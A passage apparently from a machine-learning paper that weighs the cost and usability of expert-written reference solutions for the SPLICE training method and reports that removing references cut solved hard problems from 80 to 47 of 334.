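In a field without such solutions, one expert would need about two and a half working years to write 2,500 of them, assuming two hours each, which is only a guess. SPLICE needs a solution for every new problem, so this work grows with the dataset, unlike CoRT's annotation.

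Existing solutions can also be hard to use. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* points out that experts write for human readers and leave out steps a model would need. SPLICE partly avoids this problem because the demonstrator fills in the steps and the student never sees the reference. But the tutor still has to recognise a valid argument when the reference skips part of it or takes another route.

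Doing without reference solutions would be difficult. When Yang and colleagues had their model correct its traces without a reference solution, it solved 47 of the 334 hard problems, compared with 80 with one. Its success rate per attempt fell from 1.56% to 0.17%.
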